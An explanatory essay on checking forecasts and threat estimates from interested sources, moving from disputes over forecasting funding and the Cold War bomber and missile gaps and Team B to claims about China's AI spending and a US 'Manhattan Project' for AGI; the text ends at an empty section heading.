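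One partial remedy is to tie the forecast to an upcoming experiment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results of a randomized trial of whether AI chatbots help novices with laboratory biology, and to say in advance how different results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

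The survey also lets us work out who should pay for another trial. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak would be 0.7%, against 0.3% if AI still made no difference. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and would halve the risk of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. It is worth buying if the risk is above 0.4%, which lies between the two estimates, so the trial could settle whether to buy it. A safeguard that cost $500 million a year would be worth buying above 0.1%. Both estimates exceed that, so the trial would be useless for that decision. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices to succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so by their own estimates the trial was unlikely to change the decision about the $2 billion safeguard, which makes it less valuable.

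### The 2026 dispute over funding forecasting

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied a similar test to forecasting as a whole. It estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with money and careers, had put nearly $100 million into the field. The writer, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, while other causes could point to results such as hens out of cages and malaria deaths prevented. The writer also thought that funders who found forecasts useful would pay forecasters to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools.

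A commenter had raised similar doubts in an earlier discussion, under *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, calling the funder's forecasting platforms "underwhelming" on publicly observable impact per dollar. The funder, Coefficient Giving, ended its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, before the 2026 post appeared. It continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, and its grantmakers still forecast the results of their own grants.

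FRI's chief executive replied in a *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He wrote that FRI's work had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to adopt as their models improve, and that the institute had advised senior US national security officials, but he said he could not share many of the details. His clearest public example was a tournament on existential risk. Its participants predicted that AI systems would soon max out most existing benchmarks, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on benchmark scores. Coefficient Giving then cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better benchmarks, and FRI was told that the results had played a role. The chief executive also admitted that experts and proven forecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that fitting conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs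 was still a challenge.

The critic showed that a lot of spending had left little public trace. This is weaker evidence that the spending was useless than it seems, because useful information often leaves no trace. In the grid example, even a perfect study changes the minister's choice only half the time. When it does, the minister doesn't buy protection against an attack that, 19 times in 20, never comes, so the public sees little. Still, with many grants over many years, some clear cases of useful information should have surfaced.

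The reply gives one such case, in which a funder cited a published result and then started a program, but it isn't clear whether the funder would have started the program anyway. An outsider can't give the confidential cases much weight. They may all be true, but FRI has a stake in whether people think it is useful, so its account of its own influence deserves the same scrutiny as any sponsor's forecast.

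Other participants in the *Forecasting is Way Overrated* discussion came closer to answering the critic. One said that research on how hard it would be to grow meat from cells had steered millions of dollars toward better uses, such as cage-free campaigns, though another doubted that the research had moved opinion in the right direction. An economist described using forecasts of an experiment's result to decide how many participants to recruit, a decision with a threshold. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, corrected a claim that it had received millions in grants and said that most of its income came from clients who wanted help with decisions. That is only moderate evidence that forecasts inform decisions, since clients also pay for advocacy. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, knew of no important institution that would respond differently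 to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. They saw more value in the process, because writing a forecast forces an organization to ask precise questions and bring its disagreements into the open.

On this evidence, there is a strong case against paying for more precision or more platforms with no particular user in mind. The dispute produced little evidence for or against forecasts that a named official will use for a specific decision, so the case against paying for those is weak.

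### What an advocacy forecast can still do

The threshold test assumes that a forecast has its effect by informing one decision. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* also measures impact mainly by effects on important decisions, but acknowledges that forecasts can matter in other ways. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes month by month how AI might overtake human researchers. One commenter in the 2026 dispute asked why it shouldn't count as a success, since it had plainly changed the debate and, the commenter believed, the US vice president had read it.

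On LessWrong, a related forum, a forecaster replying to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argued that the main value of this kind of work is new ways of thinking about the problem, more than specific predictions. He also helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores and revenue. The survey is meant to establish common knowledge of how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and to find out who predicts well. He said explicitly that it isn't meant to produce numbers for important decisions.

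Common knowledge can change decisions even when nobody's estimate of the danger moves. Suppose ten countries could each spend $100 million on a joint defense that saves each of them $1 billion if an attack comes, but only if enough of them join. (The figures are again invented.) Each country should join if

p × q × $1 billion > $100 million

where q is the chance that enough others will. If every government privately believes that p is 20% but thinks q is only 40%, the expected saving is $80 million and nobody joins. A widely read forecast that leaves p at 20% but convinces each government that the others are worried too might raise q to 70%. The expected saving is then $140 million, and they all join. The forecast told no government anything new about the attack, and it was still worth publishing.

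This is a fair defense of advocacy forecasts, but it applies equally to false ones. If the true chance of an attack is 3%, a frightening forecast that raises q to 90% leads each country to spend $100 million for an expected saving of $27 million. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related complaint about AI companies, arguing that the promise of AGI just over the horizon tilts many debates about how AI is affecting society. The critic of forecasting worried instead that *AI 2027* would make people concerned about AI safety look like the boy who cried wolf if its dates passed without the predicted events. The forecaster on LessWrong shared this worry but thought many readers would forgive a scenario that came true a few years late.

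An advocacy forecast can therefore be a good reason to look into a danger. Before spending money to address the danger, a government still needs an estimate of p from somebody who would have been willing to report 3%.

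## Checking a defence threat estimate: the bomber and missile gaps

In defence, the people who estimate a threat often belong to the service that would get the money to counter it. A government can seldom find a well-informed estimator with nothing at stake, but it can often find several whose stakes differ. If an army exaggerates an enemy's strength to pay for more soldiers, the air force has a reason to correct it, because the money might come out of its own budget. This example comes from a chapter on threat inflation published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants a less interventionist American foreign policy. In the chapter, "threat inflation" means any speech that exaggerates a danger, whether or not the speaker is lying.

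A reader can use that rivalry by listing competing estimates of the same quantity side by side and noting what each estimator would gain from a high number. American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s are good practice, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has released about 200 documents on them and historians know roughly how many weapons the Soviet Union had.

### How Air Force analysts reached 500 bombers

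On July 13, 1955, American air attachés in Moscow, the embassy officers who watch a foreign air force, saw 28 of the new long-range Bison bombers fly past in three groups. Air Force analysts at home assumed that about twice as many existed. Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, describes their reasoning in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (2013), a collection that the CIA published:

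1. They took the size of the Bison factory from aerial photographs that the Germans had made during the Second World War, and worked out how many planes an efficient plant of that size could build.
2. They added a "learning curve", the American aircraft makers' rule for how quickly output rises as workers gain practice.
3. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, and that the Soviets would open a second factory once the first reached its peak.
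4. They compared the result with a target list. American planners had calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy everything in the United States that they assumed it wanted to destroy.

The answer was about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The intelligence agencies adopted it in their 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast they write for the president. According to Kaplan, the number came mostly from the target list, because analysts accepted whatever evidence agreed with it. They had estimated how many bombers an efficient factory would build for a government determined to attack, with little evidence for either assumption.

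The CIA had no authority to analyze foreign forces at the time, but it could study Soviet military spending, so a group of its economists under Edward Proctor looked at bombers on that basis. They knew from other industries that they could estimate production rates from serial numbers. In photographs of the Bisons, they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, but the missing numbers suggested batches of five. Another set of markings gave the date of manufacture, and the factory did not have enough time between number 24 and number 31 to build the missing planes.

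The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the evidence from floor space, the air show and the common view of Soviet intentions. The argument was reasonable, but the economists were right. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in another CIA collection, reports that the agencies projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers between 1955 and 1957, and that the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. Some analysts later wondered whether the 28 planes at the air show included some counted twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

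Before the dispute was settled, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The bomber forecast was replaced by a forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts reused the number from the bomber forecast for missiles. Garthoff attributes the new forecast to a somewhat panicked reaction to Sputnik. Panic would explain why the agencies raised their missile forecasts that autumn, but not why they arrived at 500 again.

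### Lining up the 1960 estimates

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed too much to write a joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs. That year's National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three possible Soviet programs, and each agency said which one it believed. The table gives the number of missiles ready on launchers. The figures for mid-1961 and mid-1963 are also in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The actual numbers come from later CIA analysis that the CIA historians Parkinson and Potter report in the same collection as Kaplan.

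| Estimator | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | Stake in the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 35 | 200 | 700 | A high number justified more American bombers and missiles |
| State Department and Joint Staff | Between the CIA and the Air Force | 150 to 200, toward the high end | 400 to 700 | No weapons of their own to buy |
| CIA | Between the Army and Navy and the Air Force | 150 | 400 | No weapons to buy, but a reputation to build in military analysis |
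| Army and Navy | A few | 50 | 200 | A high number moved money to the Air Force |
| Launchers that existed | 4 | 4 | 91 | |

The services' estimates rank in the order you would expect from their budgets. One match is weak evidence, since three estimates would fall in that order by chance one time in six. But Garthoff found the same order throughout the missile dispute, and Army analysts had also sided with the CIA against the Air Force over bombers.

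Two facts weaken the case that self-interest fully explains the high estimates. The State Department's analysts had no missile programme to promote, yet their estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's. The American agencies also underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957, an error the Air Force would not have allowed if it had been inflating every threat.

Self-interest also influenced people outside the government. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, went with Senator Stuart Symington to tell Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that his staff were undercounting Soviet missile tests. An interagency committee investigated and confirmed the CIA's count of six. Lanphier objected that six could not be right because, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it.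 His rule was sound, but it implied that if the Soviets had run only six tests, they could not deploy 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff slowly accepted that the forecast was wrong.

### Why every agency was too high

The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 50 times the true number, and the Army and Navy's was about 12 times the true number. Apart from the "few" missiles that the Army and Navy expected for mid-1960, every figure in the table is at least double the actual number of launchers. The average of the services' and the CIA's distinct figures for mid-1961 (50, 150 and 200) is 133, about 33 times the true number.

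The true figure can fall outside the whole range of rival estimates if the estimators share a mistaken assumption. American agencies saw the Soviets testing a missile, the SS-6, and assumed that they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support equipment, and ran on a fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better model, and no American agency knew of the decision.

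The agencies again relied on calculations of what the Soviets would need rather than on evidence. In the foreword to the previous estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they had warned that these calculations were especially sensitive to differences between their own assumptions and those of Soviet planners. The Army's intelligence chief made the better argument in a footnote to the 1960 estimate. He wrote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", meaning signs of missiles that analysts had looked for and not found, and that rejecting this evidence as insufficient led to overestimates.

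Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Navy's intelligence chief seriously, partly because the Army and Navy were obviously competing with the Air Force for money. He also had a poor record, having refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. These were fair reasons to check the low figures, but those figures were the most accurate forecast available.

Bird and Bird, both retired CIA analysts, call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and list the difficulties the analysts faced. Foreigners could hardly travel in the Soviet Union, and the CIA had no spy with access to the missile program for most of the decade. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

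The CIA was one of the estimators, so it has a stake in that verdict too. But Bird and Bird also write that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit, and they reprint Kaplan's much harsher account. Secrecy and deception explain why every agency was uncertain and why all of them leaned high, but not why their estimates differed. The Army and the Air Force faced the same secrecy and heard the same boasts, yet the Army forecast 50 missiles and the Air Force forecast 200.

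### Proving that the missiles were not there

An analyst needed only one clear photograph to show that the Soviets had a missile site, but had to look everywhere a site could be to show that they had no more than a handful. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges, but not most of the places where the Soviets might deploy missiles. The flights over the country ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960.

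How much a partial search proves depends on whether the other side is hiding things. As an invented example, suppose the Soviets had built 20 sites at random places and photographs covered a fifth of the possible locations. The chance of missing all 20 would be 0.8^20, or about 1%, so finding nothing would be strong evidence against a large force. But if they had built only where the planes had not flown, the chance of missing all 20 would be 100%. Air Force analysts believed the search was missing the evidence, and no partial search could prove them wrong.

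CIA analysts also considered what other signs a large missile program would leave. Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile branch, used American experience to estimate that 500 missiles would require numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. Parkinson and Potter write that the analysts could explain away the lack of visible launchers but not the lack of these other signs. But in August 1960 the CIA still expected 400 launchers by mid-1963.

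That month CORONA, a secret program of photographic satellites, succeeded on its fourteenth attempt. Its capsule returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though the satellite pictures were less sharp. The first pictures did not settle the argument. In June 1961, with only part of the most likely launcher regions photographed, the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers.

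Over the summer, wider coverage showed that suspected sites were either unrelated to ICBMs or in the early stages of construction. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had already told his American and British contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. On September 21 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The Air Force still dissented, predicting that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 while they waited for newer missiles.

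By then the United States was ahead, and probably had been since 1959. The alarm had helped start or speed up about a dozen American programs for bombers, missiles and other long-range weapons.

### Team B

Fifteen years later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the agencies were now underestimating Soviet weapons. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether they reached different conclusions. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

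Team B consisted of three outside panels. Two dealt with technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet aims, and its report is the best remembered. According to the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the organizers deliberately chose members who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had to decide whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. They had 12 weeks. One of the experts who briefed them was General George Keegan, who in the late 1950s had given briefings on ICBMs that the Soviets were supposedly hiding in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

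The panel argued that the agencies relied too much on photographs and intercepted signals and too little on what Soviet leaders wrote and did. The agencies then assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error the panel called "mirror-imaging". It predicted that:

- the Soviets would produce perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, which the panel believed could reach the United States.
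- the threat to the United States might peak between 1980 and 1983.
- civilian needs were unlikely to limit Soviet spending on nuclear forces, given the country's "large and expanding" economy.
- the Soviets might well learn to find American missile submarines in the open ocean, which the agencies thought very unlikely within ten years.

The panel had no evidence of a working system for finding the submarines, and took this as a possible sign that one existed. It wrote that, given how much the Soviets were spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and that they might already have deployed something. The argument about the hidden missile site also treated the lack of a sighting as evidence of a threat.

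The Soviet Union had about half the predicted number of Backfires by 1984. The submarine breakthrough did not happen, and the forecast of a peak threat can't be graded because the panel didn't say what would count as one. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account, points out that Soviet military production and the wider economy had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s. That account needs checking too. It calls the panel's report an "October surprise" aimed at Jimmy Carter's election campaign, but the report is dated December 1976, a month after Carter won. But Garthoff also concludes that nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimates proved wrong.

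The panel also misread good new evidence that the Soviet military budget in 1970 was twice what the CIA had thought, taking it as a sign of determination. But satellites had already counted the major weapons. If those weapons cost twice as much as analysts had believed, Soviet industry was less efficient than they had thought, which was a reason to expect economic trouble.

Team B's defenders have a stronger point about the 1960s. The agencies overestimated Soviet missiles until 1961 and then underestimated them. In their 1964 estimate they saw no reason to believe the Soviets wanted to match the United States in ICBMs. The Soviets had 209 launchers in the mid-1960s and about 1,450 by 1971. The board therefore had good grounds for wanting an outside check, even though the panel it helped to pick overestimated the threat.

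Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. He pointed out that an American defense secretary could now say he was preparing to prevail in a nuclear war and attract little attention, although the doctrine of the previous decades held that neither side could win one. This is evidence that Team B's way of thinking had spread in Washington, but it doesn't show whether its forecasts of Soviet forces were right.

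A Senate committee reviewed the episode in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) without judging who was right about the Soviets. It found that outside review was legitimate and that the two technical panels had been useful. It also agreed that the official estimate said too little about Soviet aims. But it concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" what the panel on aims would find. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

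The panel had meanwhile applied this section's check to the agencies. In 1967 they had expected cost to restrain Soviet missile defenses. The panel noticed that by 1971 they no longer made that argument, at a time when Washington was debating its own missile defenses and negotiating limits with Moscow. The panel called this a strong circumstantial case that policy had influenced intelligence. It had no direct proof, but the suspicion was reasonable, because an agency that buys no weapons may still want to avoid endangering a president's treaty.

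### Running the check on a new estimate

1. **Find all the estimates, including the footnotes.** The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and got its figures from the Air Force alone. Its strategists tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were being generous to the optimists. They didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

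2. **Write down each estimator's interest first, as with any sponsor.** Include loyalties to a policy as well as to a budget. If the numbers then fall in the order you predicted, treat the gaps between them as partly a product of interest. Look for the same order in earlier disputes before relying on it.

3. **Keep the interested estimates.** A rival's self-serving figure may be the closest. Don't average them either, because they may all rest on one assumption. Find that assumption and ask what the number would be without it.

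4. **Separate what somebody has counted from what somebody has calculated.** In August 1960 the agencies could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. Ask for the list of sightings. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites that it shared with the other agencies only after an interagency committee, led by one of its own colonels, demanded it. Reviewers went through about 95 locations and confirmed one, the test range. The same request is worth making of anyone who says how many AI chips a rival such as China has.

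5. **Ask what would make each estimator lower the number.** Find out how much of the territory they have searched, and what they would accept as proof of absence. Nothing could have satisfied an analyst who thought the missiles were in monasteries.

6. **Take out the safety margin.** Garthoff writes that estimators leaned toward the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only buy too much insurance. The decision threshold already allows for that difference, so if an analyst also turns 5% into 15% for safety's sake, the country pays for the same caution twice.

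## Checking claims about China's AI spending and aims

American claims about China's AI are hard to judge for the same reasons that the old estimates of Soviet missiles were. The people who make such claims often want money, and some of what they describe is secret. A reader can still largely assess four of these claims, made between 2017 and 2024, by asking where each came from, what evidence supports it, and what request came with it.

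### The $70 billion figure

In July 2018 General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force told an Air Force Association audience that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. The method behind the estimate is not public. Jamieson did not say that the money would come from the state, but MIT Technology Review found that people in Washington were citing the figure as a projection of Chinese government spending. An opinion article in The Hill compared it with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020.

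In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a bottom-up estimate for 2018.

1. China's finance ministry reported $63.3 billion of government research and development: $9.4 billion of basic research, and $53.9 billion of applied research and development.
2. For basic research, they used grants from the country's largest funder, the National Natural Science Foundation, as a sample. A keyword search found 1,268 AI grants, worth 3.1% of the money. The foundation's own accounts put AI at 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation. They settled on 1% to 3%, which is $90 million to $290 million.
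3. For applied work, they sorted 594 projects from 40 government funding calls. Only 22 were about AI on a strict definition, but 85 were if robots and "smart" systems counted. They allowed for the size of each program and for the hardware in the broader group, and used 3% to 10%, or $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion.
4. The ministry left another $44.8 billion of science spending unexplained. They treated all of it as military, which they thought unlikely, assumed that 60% paid for research, and gave AI 1% to 10% of that. This added $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion.

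The total is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. More than half the width of that range comes from applied work, where the main question is whether a robot or a "smart" factory counts as AI. Acharya and Arnold had very little confidence in the exact figures, but they were fairly sure that China was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research. By their figures, the Chinese state spent about $90 billion on research of every kind, including presumed military money, so $70 billion on AI would have been more than three-quarters of it.

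People who believe the higher figures often point to guidance funds, state-backed venture funds that announce enormous sums. Acharya and Arnold found 48 with a plausible interest in AI and combined targets of $628 billion. But China's guidance funds had together raised no more than a third of what they announced, and a well-documented fund that invested unusually fast spent 20% of its capital a year. At those rates, the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion a year across all technologies. Acharya and Arnold thought that at most $2 billion to $8 billion of this might have gone to AI companies. Adding the top of that range to the top of the research range gives about $16 billion, so spending would have had to quadruple in two years to reach $70 billion.

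CSET has interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that CSET received money from Coefficient Giving, which focuses partly on catastrophic risks, and that several former CSET staff later helped design American limits on chip exports to China. A high estimate of China's effort would have helped supporters of those limits more than a low one, which makes CSET's low estimate more believable.

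### "Three times the U.S. Government"

On July 18, 2023, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI". The quote is from the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Scale prepares data for AI systems and had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

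*Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2023), a paper for a Senate forum that December, gives the figures behind the ratio. It puts the Chinese government's 2023 AI spending at $14.75 billion and President Biden's latest AI budget request at $5.5 billion, a ratio of 2.7.

The first number, $14.75 billion, is a forecast for the whole Chinese AI market, including companies, rather than a measure of government spending. It appears in CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a report by a Chinese state broadcaster, and comes from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) puts the United States at more than half of the world total, or more than $77 billion. By the same measure, US spending was forecast to be more than five times China's.

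Fox News reported Wang's claim as a comparison of government spending, but TIME left out that limit and reported that China was spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools. Wang had encouraged this by dropping the word "government" later in the same testimony. Without that limit, the ratio is wrong by a factor of about 15.

Wang also wrote that in 2020 China had spent ten times more than the United States on military AI "proportionally", citing a 2021 CSET study. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had opened the July hearing with nearly the same figure. But according to The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat*, the study found that the two militaries spent about the same amount. The study based its Chinese figure, $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, on more than 18,300 contracts, the South China Morning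 Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reported. With equal spending, AI's share of the military budget could be ten times larger in China only if China's budget were a tenth of America's, and even the official Chinese budget was about a quarter of America's.

Wang asked Congress for $500 million for AI-ready datasets, $100 million for testing AI systems, and $200 million for putting AI to use in each military service. Scale had a product or project in each of these areas, and he said so openly. This doesn't show that he knew the ratio was wrong, since a busy executive could easily misread a headline about "China's AI market spending". Because he gave dollar figures, anyone can correct the mistake, which nobody can do with Jamieson's $70 billion.

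The Aspen Institute (2024) warned Congress that comparing only government funding is misleading because so much American research money is private. The table below shows its figures for venture capital, along with figures for technology companies from Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. Aberdeen, an asset manager, cautions that its Chinese total may be too low.

| What is counted | China | United States |
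|---|---|---|
| Government AI research (China 2018, US plans for 2020) | $2.0 to $8.4 billion | About $5 billion |
| Military AI, per year, around 2020 | $1.6 to $2.7 billion | About the same |
| All spending on AI systems, 2023 forecast | $14.75 billion | More than $77 billion |
| Venture capital for AI companies, 2013 to 2022 | $82 billion | $213 billion |
| Technology companies' AI infrastructure since 2022 | About $67 billion | More than $865 billion |

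Wang's ratio compares the Chinese figure in the third row with an American figure of the kind in the first.

The 2018 range for government spending is too old to quote as current. Recent estimates are easier to find for companies. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) also describes a new $138 billion national venture fund. If it raised and spent money as CSET assumed the older funds did, it would invest about $9 billion a year across AI, robotics and other technologies. A fund run from Beijing may invest more than that, so Chinese state spending has probably grown a good deal since 2018, but outsiders can't say by how much.

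### Altman's "A.G.I. Manhattan Project"

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, told US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that Beijing had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in other meetings. After one, he promised to send evidence but never did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

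An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Altman told the magazine that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way. In that answer, he did not deny that he asked for money or cited China.

The report relies on what unnamed officials remembered nine years later, so the exact wording is uncertain. Altman could have heard about a real plan, which China's State Council published in 2017, to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But that was a public industrial plan, not a crash program to build AGI. CSET estimates that basic AI research got at most $290 million in China's open budget in 2018, which leaves little room for such a program. Budget tables can't rule out that Beijing hid one in the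 $44.8 billion that the finance ministry didn't explain, so, as with the missiles in the monasteries, the burden of proof is on whoever makes the claim.

The same reporting describes another OpenAI idea from that period, which staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said the aim was a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because not funding it would be dangerous. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, says he was not serious, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* notes that OpenAI disputes that anyone took the idea seriously. Executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. If the account is right, people at the company understood by 2017 that a government's fear of its rivals could bring them money. That is a reason to ask for evidence for what Altman told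 the officials, whether or not he believed it.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

The next call for a Manhattan Project came publicly on November 19, 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission wanted the Pentagon to help give the project priority. It also asked for multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a LessWrong thread, discusses that request.

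Unlike Scale and OpenAI, the commission does not compete for contracts. But one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. He publicly argued for the program on historical grounds, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

That is a reason to want AGI first, but it isn't evidence that China is trying to build it. The report's comparison of the two countries isn't evidence of that either. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling them "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one critical or emerging technology to the next. This could be true if China led in batteries and the United States in AI.

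The missing evidence matters because a crash program might be worth its cost and dangers if Beijing were close to AGI, but could start a race if Beijing isn't trying to build it. The original Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German atomic bomb, and Allied investigators later found that Germany had been nowhere near building one.

Axios (2025) described the commission's annual report as a roadmap for Congress and interviewed two commissioners about the AGI proposal. In 2021, an earlier body, the National Security Commission on AI, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

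### Whether the claims raised Pentagon budgets

The Pentagon asked for $874 million for AI in fiscal year 2022, gave no figure for 2023, and asked for $1.8 billion for 2024 (Elkind, 2023, *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'*). An expert quoted in the article called the contest with China "the arms race of our generation".

Wang's testimony can't explain the doubling, because the Pentagon had made its request by April 2023 and he testified in July. Nor can ChatGPT, since Wang noted that officials had settled that budget well before the chatbot came out in November 2022. The wider story of a race could have contributed, as it had been circulating since 2017. POGO, a watchdog group that often opposes Pentagon spending, argued in *Inflating China Threat to Balloon Pentagon Budget* (2021) that alarm about China grew just as politicians discussed cuts.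 It counted 57% more news stories mentioning the Chinese military in 2020 than in 2019. But China was building up its forces over the same years, so a real threat could also explain the rise in coverage.

The sums are also hard to compare across years. The $4 billion that The Hill's writers used for 2020 came from a count of AI and machine learning research across the Pentagon's budget, and it is more than twice the "record" request for 2024. A sponsor can make Chinese spending look larger relative to American spending by using a broad count for China and a narrow one for the United States.

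### What Chinese plans say

China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to use AI in industry and services to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", so a translation can make an official's statement sound more ambitious than the original.

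Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many sectors, not AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* makes the same argument and says American companies are the ones racing.

A government could publish modest plans while running a secret program, so physical signs are better evidence than published plans, as they were with the Soviet missiles. A crash program for AGI would need an enormous concentration of chips and electricity, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralize computing power. Transformer also has a stake, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving and its article grew out of a paper by critics of the race story.

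Some evidence does suggest that China could pursue AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. Official plans did not mention AGI in 2025 but mentioned it cautiously in 2026. China also has what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own semiconductors. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, and Chan thinks those controls drove much of the effort. An AGI program would need chips most of all, so success would make it easier for Beijing to change its mind and pursue AGI.

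### Spending less and staying close

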